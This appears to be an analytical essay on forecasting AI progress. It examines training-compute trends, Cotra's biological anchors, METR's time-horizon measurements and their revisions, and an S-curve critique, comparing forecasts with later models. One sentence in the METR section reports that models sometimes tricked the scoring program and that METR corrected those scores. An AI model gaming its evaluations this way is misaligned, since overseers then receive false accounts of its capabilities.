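OpenAI's 2018 post *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as *AI and Compute*, made the trend famous. It estimated the compute behind well-known results, using two methods where possible. For AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, the first method multiplied the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the data. The second multiplied the training time by the speed of the two graphics chips, which were assumed to run at a third of their peak. The methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day.

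AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system that DeepMind announced in October 2017, used 300,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. That is 18 doublings in five years, or one every 3.4 months, equivalent to 11.5-fold growth a year. From 1959 to 2012, training compute had doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law. OpenAI warned that past trends couldn't show how long the growth would last, but thought it could continue for several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough.

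The trend of compute doubling every 3.4 months had already stopped. Training AlphaGo Zero took about 1.5 × 10²³ operations. GPT-3, the largest model when it came out 31 months later, took about twice as many, 3 × 10²³. The trend implied growth of more than 500-fold over that period, which was eight doublings too high. GPT-3 used the amount of compute that the trend implied for early 2018. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, and an error of that size would account for less than two of the eight doublings.

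The forum post *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* nevertheless counted GPT-3 as a confirmation, because its training compute reached the thousands of petaflop/s-days that the author expected for 2020. But GPT-3 used about 3,500 petaflop/s-days, only about twice the roughly 1,700 that AlphaGo Zero had used in 2017.

About half of the error came from the starting point. Even assuming 4-fold growth a year, a forecast starting from AlphaGo Zero would have been four doublings too high by GPT-3's release. AlphaGo Zero was unusual in spending most of its compute on simulated games to generate its training data. A line fitted to record-setting results is very sensitive to points like this, and Epoch AI later left AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master out of its preferred fit.

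The other half came from the growth rate, which reflected a one-time burst. According to OpenAI, most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight chips, and the large ones from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. Going from one chip to a hundred is cheap for a large company. Epoch AI suggests that growth slowed once runs passed about 10²² operations and needed large dedicated clusters, though it isn't confident in this explanation.

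Spending could not have kept up with the trend for long in any case. The hardware for the largest runs in 2018 cost a few million dollars, and OpenAI argued that the limits were far away because the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. But spending that doubled every 3.4 months would grow 200,000-fold, from $5 million to $1 trillion, in five years, and a 40% annual improvement in chips would extend that by less than a year. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* calculated that, without better hardware, the trend would require $10–100 billion for a single run in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, cost around $500 million.

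Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, pointed out that the same data could support a forecast of slower progress. If the advances since 2012 had needed ten times more compute every year, they should slow down when budgets could no longer keep pace. The largest runs did almost stop growing, but language models, the most important kind of model, grew fastest in those same years because they were still far below the compute record and could catch up. Epoch AI found that their training compute grew 9.5-fold a year from mid-2017, and that growth among the largest ones slowed in about mid-2020, when they reached the frontier.

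### Epoch AI's slower trend

In February 2022 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train notable models had grown about 4-fold a year since 2010. A model counts as notable if it is highly cited, widely used, historically important or the best on a recognised benchmark, so the estimate does not depend on a few records. An update in May 2024, with three times as many data points, found growth of 4.1-fold a year, and Epoch AI recommended 4- to 5-fold a year as the baseline for the near future.

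The estimated growth rate still depends heavily on which AI models are included. Using only data up to June 2020, Epoch AI estimates 3.2-fold growth a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for those among the ten largest at their release. OpenAI's earlier analysis of record-setting models gave 11.5-fold for part of the same decade. For the ten-largest group, Epoch AI found that an exponential whose growth rate drops in about 2018 fitted better than one with a constant rate, and that a hyperbolic curve fitted worse than either.

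The table compares forecasts based on 4-fold and 5-fold annual growth in training compute with the largest models that have published estimates. Epoch AI made the forecasts for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, starting from GPT-3. The forecasts for the two later models start from Gemini Ultra.

| Model | Forecast at 4-fold | Forecast at 5-fold | Estimated compute | Error (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
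| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | −1.0 to +0.6 |
| Gemini Ultra (December 2023) | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | −0.3 to +0.7 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | −0.2 to +0.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 4.2 × 10²⁷ | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | +1.3 to +2.2 |

For more than three years after the first estimate, the trend was accurate to within one doubling. By September 2026, the largest known run was 8 to 11 months behind it. Extending the trend of doubling every 3.4 months from AlphaGo Zero to the same month gives an estimate 19 doublings too high.

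It is unclear whether growth has slowed since 2025. The record for training compute grew only 1.9-fold in the 14 months between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, but two models from different companies are weak evidence of a new rate. The record may also be higher than the known figures show. The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's database and notes that about half of the notable models have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. One undisclosed run with two to four times the compute of GPT-6 Astra would put the frontier back on trend. Epoch AI still reports 5-fold growth a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6, but a change in the last year has only a small effect on a slope fitted to six years of data.

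### Biological anchors

The best-known attempt to forecast the date of advanced AI from compute trends is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, written at Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how many operations it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, then forecast when a developer could afford them.

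Cotra took the requirement from biology. If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and needs about 10⁹ seconds, or 30 years, to reach adult skill, the total is 10²⁴ operations. Repeating the computation done by all nervous systems during evolution would take about 10⁴¹. She gave most weight to estimates between these, which assume a neural network of roughly brain-like size that learns as inefficiently as existing ones do.

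Transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year t when

S(t) × P(t) × A(t) ≥ C

Here C is the compute required with 2020 methods, S is spending on the largest run, P is operations per dollar and A is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020. Cotra assumed that S would be $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years until it reached about 1% of US GDP. In the model, P started at about 10¹⁷ in 2020 and doubled every two and a half years, while A doubled every two to three years.

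If C is 10³³ and A doubles every two and a half years, the left side is 1.6 × 10²⁷ in 2025 and grows about 2.5-fold a year, so it reaches C in about 2040. Making C ten times larger delays the date by 2.6 years. The gap of 17 orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution figures therefore moves the date by more than 40 years, even without counting the slower growth caused by the limit on spending.

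Cotra combined the anchors into a probability distribution with a median of about 2050. In August 2022 she moved her personal median to about 2040. She had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, that such a system could probably learn from shorter tasks than she had assumed, and that early successes would attract more spending and research. In a discussion published in late 2023, she gave a median of 13 years, or about 2036, for a related milestone, AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs.

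Cotra's hardware assumption has held up well. It implies a 1.32-fold improvement a year, while Epoch AI has measured 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Her spending forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was about twice the estimated cost of Grok 4. She assumed spending would grow 1.41-fold a year after 2025, which looks much too low compared with the recent trend of 3.5-fold a year, though that trend covers only a short period.

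The most consequential error was underestimating algorithmic progress. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Using eight months in the example above moves the date from 2040 to about 2031. By 2020, OpenAI had already measured a 17-month doubling in efficiency on one image-recognition task and much faster gains elsewhere. In translation, for example, a newer design surpassed a three-year-old one with 61 times less compute, which means efficiency doubled about every six months.

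Nobody has yet been able to check the compute requirement itself. GPT-4 used 20 times the lifetime figure without transforming the economy, so the unadjusted figure was too low. This result rules out little of the range above it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that compute-based models now have central estimates in the 2030s. They also call for independent tests of these models, because the field has few resolved forecasts to calibrate against.

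### Money, power and chips

Longer training runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, partly because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length in about 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else made up the difference, compute growth would slow from 5-fold to about 2.9-fold a year.

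The obvious replacement is more chips, and companies can still add them. Epoch AI measures capacity in Nvidia H100 chips, each of which performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If chips deliver 40% of their peak for 90 days, a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's takes about 300,000 H100s. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by January 2028. Ninety days on all of Hyperion would provide about 1.2 × 10²⁸ operations, while 5-fold annual growth from GPT-6 Astra would require about 8 × 10²⁷ by then. There will probably be enough chips to continue the old trend for another year or so, if a company is willing to use a whole site to train one model for three months.

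Power limits the growth of training compute mainly because of construction time. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the consumption of a million US homes, takes about two years to build. Forecasters can therefore estimate much of the capacity for 2028 from projects already under way, so compute is easier to forecast two years ahead than ten.

Over a longer period, the total supply of chips matters more. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. The leading companies have grown faster by taking a larger share of the supply. You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for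 all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has tripled each year.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) works out how long frontier labs' compute can keep growing faster than the world's total. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total.

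Sustaining 4-fold annual growth would then require global capital spending on AI to more than double every year, even with better chips. That spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If it were $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled annually, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy. Otherwise, compute growth would slow within a few years, although models could still improve through better chips, better methods and companies' existing computing capacity.

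### More capability from less compute

Even an accurate compute forecast can mislead about capability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how OpenAI produced a better model with a smaller training run. Developers first pre-train a language model on huge amounts of text, then post-train it to behave usefully and solve problems. Most used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. From September 2024, new techniques for training models to reason made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques let developers cut pre-training compute tenfold for the same performance. In its illustration, this lowers the cost of training a model from $202 million to $22 million.

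Forecasters who extended the pattern of earlier GPT models overestimated GPT-5's training compute. Each model had been about 100 times larger than the last, so GPT-5 should have needed around 10²⁷ operations, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes. GPT-6 Astra only came close to that figure a year later. Epoch AI correctly forecast that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra's total is about 15 times Epoch AI's low-precision estimate for GPT-4.5.

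In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. Some larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat their smaller rivals. Capability still grew faster towards the end of this period. The ECI has recently risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. A forecast based on the size of the best models would have implied a slowdown.

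The size of the final training run has also become a poorer measure of a developer's effort. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Much of that went to experiments, while the final run for its flagship model shrank. A large model can also generate training data for a smaller one, and forecasters have no agreed rule for whether to count the larger model's training compute in the smaller model's total.

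## The time-horizon trend and what it predicted

Once developers could build better models with smaller training runs, forecasters needed to measure capability separately from training compute. Many now use METR's time horizon. In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and extended this trend to forecast when AI would complete tasks that take people a month. The horizon has since grown considerably faster.

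### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. In the version it used until late 2026, the shortest tasks take a person a second or two, and none takes more than 30 hours. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's paper, gives the example of speeding up a Python program with a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

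METR measures how long a task takes by paying professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to complete it as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. Fithian reports that for 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate. The people METR hires have never seen the project before, so according to METR, a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the code might be much faster.

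Each AI model then attempts each task several times, usually six to eight. METR's staff look for attempts in which the model tricked the scoring program, correct those scores, and count every attempt as a pass or a fail. They then fit a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success, p, from the task's length, t. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the equation:

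p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t = h. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any other success rate. For 80% it is

h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With a 50% horizon of h = 12 hours and a slope of β = 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is 71 minutes. The same curve predicts a 98% success rate on a one-minute task, 40% on a 24-hour task and 22% on a 100-hour task. The slope is so gentle that the 50% point is hard to locate. Success falls by only ten percentage points between 12 and 24 hours, so a ten-point error in the success rate on long tasks changes the estimated horizon by a factor of about two.

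A model may solve some tasks at its 50% horizon every time and fail others every time. METR's example is GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

To get a confidence interval, METR draws task families, tasks and attempts at random from its data, allowing repeats, and refits the curve. It does this many times and takes the middle 95% of the results. The interval shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks are in the collection, but it doesn't account for error in the human times.

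Finally, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release dates of frontier models, and the slope gives the doubling time. METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so, as Fithian notes, the exponential growth comes from the data and not from the method. For models up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. It saw no reason to fit an S-curve because growth hadn't slowed, although other forecasters have since fitted S-curves to the same data.

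### The March 2025 forecast

METR's original data covered 170 tasks and 12 models. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in late February 2025, had a horizon of just under an hour, which is almost 11 doublings in six years. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), METR's trend implied that frontier models would first handle month-long tasks between 2027 and 2031.

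A simple calculation reproduces much of this range. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 7.4 doublings above one hour. The horizon reaches a month in mid-2029 if each doubling takes seven months, or in mid-2027 if each takes four. METR already had some evidence for the faster rate. According to the LessWrong essay *METR time horizons now 10x year*, the original report noted that the horizon might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, though this was based on only six data points.

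The table projects both rates forward from a one-hour time horizon in late February 2025 and compares the results with METR's later estimates. The first three estimates are from January 2026. METR lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20% in March, and the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 includes that correction.

| Model | 7-month doubling | 4-month doubling | METR's estimate | 7-month forecast too low by (doublings) | 4-month forecast too low by (doublings) |
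|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 1.2 hours | 1.3 hours | 2.0 hours | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 3.6 hours | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.4 hours | 4.7 hours | 5.3 hours | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | 12 hours | 2.0 | 0.7 |

The seven-month trend predicted a 12-hour horizon in March 2027, almost 14 months too late, even though the forecast was less than a year old. The four-month trend's date was about three months too late. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, includes the four-month trend's forecast of 7.2 hours but not the seven-month trend's 3.1 hours.

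A low starting estimate is unlikely to explain why the seven-month trend underpredicted Claude Opus 4.6. METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran from 32 to 106 minutes. Starting from 106 minutes, the trend gives 5.4 hours in February 2026, just inside the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. For that to be the explanation, METR must have underestimated the older model and overestimated the newer one, both by about as much as the intervals allow. But the two models took largely the same tasks, so most errors in the tasks would push both estimates in the same direction.

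### Shorter doubling times

Forecasters noticed the faster growth during 2025 but disagreed about how much weight to give it. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. He had thought an eight-hour horizon was possible by then, and concluded from GPT-5 that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than before.

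METR revised the measurements behind that judgement in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the new task collection, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, for a total of 228. On the new collection, GPT-5's horizon was 3 hours 34 minutes, 55% longer than on the old one, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 7% longer. The doubling time calculated from just these two models fell from 126 days to 89. A forecaster who had read the latest data correctly before the revision would still have started from the wrong figures, as with the AIDS counts of the late 1980s.

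The revision raised the estimates for most recent models and lowered those for the two retested versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Both changes made the trend steeper. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which METR attributed mainly to the new mix of tasks. Changing the software used to run the tests had only a small effect. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR hadn't retested GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the earliest estimates could not change.

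The table collects the published doubling times:

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2024 | 6.1 |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 | 4.4 |
| METR, January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 6.5 |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 4.3 |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 2.9 |
| METR, November 2026 | Recent frontier models, new tasks | 3.6 |

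In March 2026, METR corrected its curve fitting. Its software had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This lowered the 80% horizons of all models but raised the 50% horizons of the strongest ones, because their shallower curves crossed 50% at longer task lengths. A 20% reduction in a horizon is about a third of a doubling, or just over a month of progress at the recent rate.

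By then the best models were solving most of the tasks. On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, together with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. That was the last model added to the old chart, which never included GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. METR warned against treating the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

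METR published new estimates in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the main change was the addition of much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including tasks that require judgement, on which the models did worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

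If a work week is 40 hours, that result fits the faster trends well. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, 19 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Starting again from one hour, the forecast for that date is 6.6 hours with a seven-month doubling time, 27 hours with a four-month doubling time and 39 hours with a 3.6-month doubling time. The seven-month forecast was about 2.6 doublings too low, and the four-month forecast was about 0.6 doublings too low. The comparison is approximate because the tasks have changed and a work week is a round figure.

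METR's headline estimate in March 2025 was a doubling every seven months. Both news reports say the original chart showed a doubling every four months, which makes the change to 3.6 look smaller than it was. Even so, the sequence of seven, four and 3.6 months isn't good evidence that growth is still accelerating, because METR's January estimate for models since 2024 was already 2.9 months. These estimates cover different periods and tasks, and they are consistent with a single acceleration in about 2024 followed by steady exponential growth at the new rate.

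Other data also point to a change in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several capability measures clearly accelerated around the time of the first reasoning models. These measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model learns from whether its attempts succeed. Epoch AI cautions that harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much.

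In early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* used this explanation to forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been multiplying the compute they used for reinforcement learning from a small base, and they could not keep doing so once it made up a sizeable share of their total. The essay's chart showed seven-month doublings returning by the end of 2026. The November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time shows no slowdown so far. The argument about compute may still prove right in 2027, but the date in the chart was too early.

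METR's forecast of month-long tasks is also unresolved. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, the horizon would have to double twice more to reach 167 hours. That would take until about May 2027 at the recent rate, or until the end of 2027 if the seven-month rate returned immediately. Both dates are near the early end of METR's range.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Possible forecasts differed mostly because of the period used to estimate the doubling time. Extending Claude Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon to the end of 2026 gives 18.5 hours with the long-run doubling time of seven months. With the doubling times in METR's data at the time, it gives 27 hours using the trend since 2023 and 65 hours using the trend since 2024. Cotra's median was between the first two figures, and the third was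 well above her 80th percentile of 40 hours.

By March 5, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after its predecessor, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, more than twice as long. She didn't take that estimate literally and gave more weight to the tasks the model had solved. Of the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's collection that METR expected to take people more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Outside METR's tests, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take one person weeks or months, although the agents' work had flaws and the instructions were unusually precise. With ten months of progress still to come, she no longer found it plausible that AI would fail half the time on 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, and she guessed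 that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by then.

The new tasks allow a rough check of these forecasts. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was 40 hours in September, it had already reached Cotra's original 80th percentile. At the recent rate, the best model would reach about 70 hours by the end of December. Her January median would then be 1.5 doublings too low, and her range would have an interval score of about 5.5, compared with 1.4 if it had contained the outcome. The March figure of 100 hours would be about half a doubling too high, which is less than the measurement uncertainty.

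### How much the horizon depends on the analysis

METR's note on modelling assumptions examined how much the time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 would change under other reasonable assumptions. The model had the longest horizon at the time, so fewer tasks constrained its curve, and the choice of assumptions affected its estimate more than those for older models.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
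|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Perfect results on all tasks under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Same slope β for every model | 8.4 hours |
| Adjustment for noise in the human times | 7.6 hours |
| Tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks and noise adjustment | 5.3 hours |

In the second row, giving the model better results shortens its 50% horizon because of how the logistic curve is fitted. The curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail them. The standard fitting method penalizes a failure ten times as heavily when the curve predicted 99.9% success as when it predicted 50%. A few careless errors on easy tasks therefore make the curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR tested this by replacing the model's failures on short tasks with successes. The curve became steeper, the 50% horizon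 fell by a quarter, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

Using one slope for all models removes some of this sensitivity. METR tested each method's predictions on groups of similar tasks left out of the fit, and the shared slope did best. Estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information. This is a good reason to prefer a figure nearer eight hours for Claude Opus 4.6, although METR's interval includes both estimates.

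Excluding public tasks changed most models' horizons by 5 to 10%, but cut Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of that drop came from a few machine-learning tasks that involve making a program faster or better. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. Claude Opus 4.6 also did well on this kind of optimisation in other tests. A few tasks that suit one model can therefore add several hours to its estimated horizon.

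The human times vary greatly. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks are probably shorter than they appear, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest. To correct for this, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to a data set without noise. This lowered the horizon from 12 hours to 7.6, but METR could not rule out a correction of zero or one as large as 60%. In a cruder check, METR counted every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

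ErnestScribbler found an error in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which leaves out people who gave up or got the task wrong and might have needed much longer. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%.

The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 could therefore plausibly be five hours or well over 12. The highest and lowest figures in the table differ by 1.2 doublings, which is only about four months of progress at the recent rate. Even the lowest figure is 0.8 doublings above the seven-month forecast, and the four-month forecast of 7.2 hours falls within the table's range.

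Fithian's re-analysis mainly affects older models. In METR's equation, a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time its length doubles. Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a spline, a curve that can bend but, in this case, never turn downwards. A more elaborate version used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and student ability together. This version was applied to the results of 26 AI systems and gives each task its own difficulty, which depends on how long the task takes humans, the group of similar tasks it belongs to and a random remainder.

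On all 12 of Fithian's measures, both versions predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a logistic curve with a shared slope. The improvement came mostly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, a range where difficulty barely rises with task length. Some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals, but the three methods gave almost the same curves for the strongest models.

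### Why the doubling time is more reliable

An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor has no effect on the doubling time. If the true horizon is c times the measured one, then

log₂(ch) = log₂ c + log₂ h

The line shifts up or down by log₂ c but keeps its slope, which is why the doubling time barely changed in ErnestScribbler's re-analysis.

Errors that affect only the newest models change the slope, but they change it less when the trend is long. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is 14.4 doublings, or one every 5.8 months. If the latest figure is too high by 1.2 doublings and the first is right, the doubling time is 6.4 months.

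The same error matters much more over a single year. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the estimates imply 3.6 doublings in 11.4 months, or one every 3.2 months. If the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, the doubling time was 4.7 months. If it was 66 hours, the top of METR's interval, the doubling time was 1.9 months. Forecasters usually want the recent rate because the rate has changed, but it is less certain than the long-run rate. These figures still support the finding that the horizon has been doubling faster than every seven months, but they don't show whether the current doubling time is three months or nearly five, a difference of 1.5 doublings over the following year.

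The choice of tasks also affects the rate. METR's January 2026 revision shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, twice as much as any of ErnestScribbler's variations. Selection may also bias the trend, because METR fits it to models that were the best available at release, and a model is more likely to qualify if METR has overestimated its horizon. These overestimates have probably grown as the intervals have widened, which would make the recent trend look somewhat too steep.

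METR's estimate of the doubling time could also be wrong in the opposite direction if METR assigned its most skilled people to the hardest tasks. The recorded times for those tasks would then be shorter than the people who did the easier tasks would have needed, so METR would have underestimated the horizons of recent models and overestimated the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and has asked METR for the necessary information.

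Fithian's results also support the steady growth. Item-response theory gives each model an ability score based on its results on every task, without converting them into hours. After rescaling, these scores matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Fithian's own time horizons did. So METR's straight line may reflect steadily rising ability better than it measures the length of task a model can do. A forecaster can extend the ability trend with some confidence, but converting it to hours requires knowing how difficulty rises with task length.

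Nobody knew how difficulty increased with length for tasks longer than those in METR's old collection. Fithian points out that it might rise steeply beyond a day or barely rise at all, and a straight-line fit to shorter tasks would not reveal which. Cotra gives a reason to expect difficulty to level off. Several people can divide a month-long project into parts, though they can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, and most projects that take years already consist of smaller ones. If AI agents could divide work well enough, a model that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might make progress on software projects of any size, and its time horizon would jump instead of doubling at regular intervals.

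METR's definition rules out the simplest version of this, because it counts a thousand independent one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Cotra also doubts that agents could divide every project so cleanly, since planning a six-month project in enough detail for people who know nothing about the rest of it might itself be a two-month task. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring long tasks by how many days a large team would need. A project that a team can split up would count as much shorter on that scale, and METR's published doubling times would no longer apply.

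## The case that AI progress is an S-curve

METR extrapolates an exponential because it has seen no sign that growth is slowing. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to METR's time horizons and finds an inflection point on June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper's publication. METR had also fitted an S-curve in its original paper, but that curve's inflection point was far in the future.

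### Two S-curve models of the time horizon

Ge and colleagues used 15 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, each among the best when it came out. Their simpler model is a single S-curve:

h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The other two parameters set how steep the curve is and when it bends.

Their more elaborate model separates base ability, which comes mainly from training on large amounts of text, from the ability that developers add by training a model to reason step by step:

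h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

Base ability b and reasoning ability r each follow an S-curve, and r is zero for models without reasoning training. In this account, bigger models and more data drove growth until they became too expensive to scale. Reasoning then became the main driver, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The fitted inflection points are November 21, 2024 for base ability and June 6, 2026 for reasoning ability.

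Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error. The last column gives the square root, which is a typical error in minutes:

| Curve | Fitted to | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Horizons | 27 | 5 |
| Base and reasoning as S-curves | Results on individual tasks | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 | 18 |
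| Base and reasoning as splines | Results on individual tasks | 512 | 23 |
| Base and reasoning as exponentials | Results on individual tasks | 2,875 | 54 |

The single S-curve clearly has the lowest error in the table, but it is the only curve that Ge and colleagues fitted by minimising that error, which they acknowledge makes the comparison unfair. They also acknowledge that they scored every curve on the data they had fitted it to, and that their models have more parameters than METR's. With only 15 data points, they saw no way to hold some back for a test.

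Measuring errors in minutes also gives the early models almost no weight. GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds, and a curve that predicted 200 seconds, a hundred times too long, would add 11 to the sum of squared errors. A curve that was only 10% off for GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks, would add 188. The single S-curve therefore mostly describes the models since o1-preview, whose horizons rose along a nearly straight line. METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, which count a doubling equally at any length. This suits the measurements better, because the uncertainty in an estimate grows roughly in proportion to its length.

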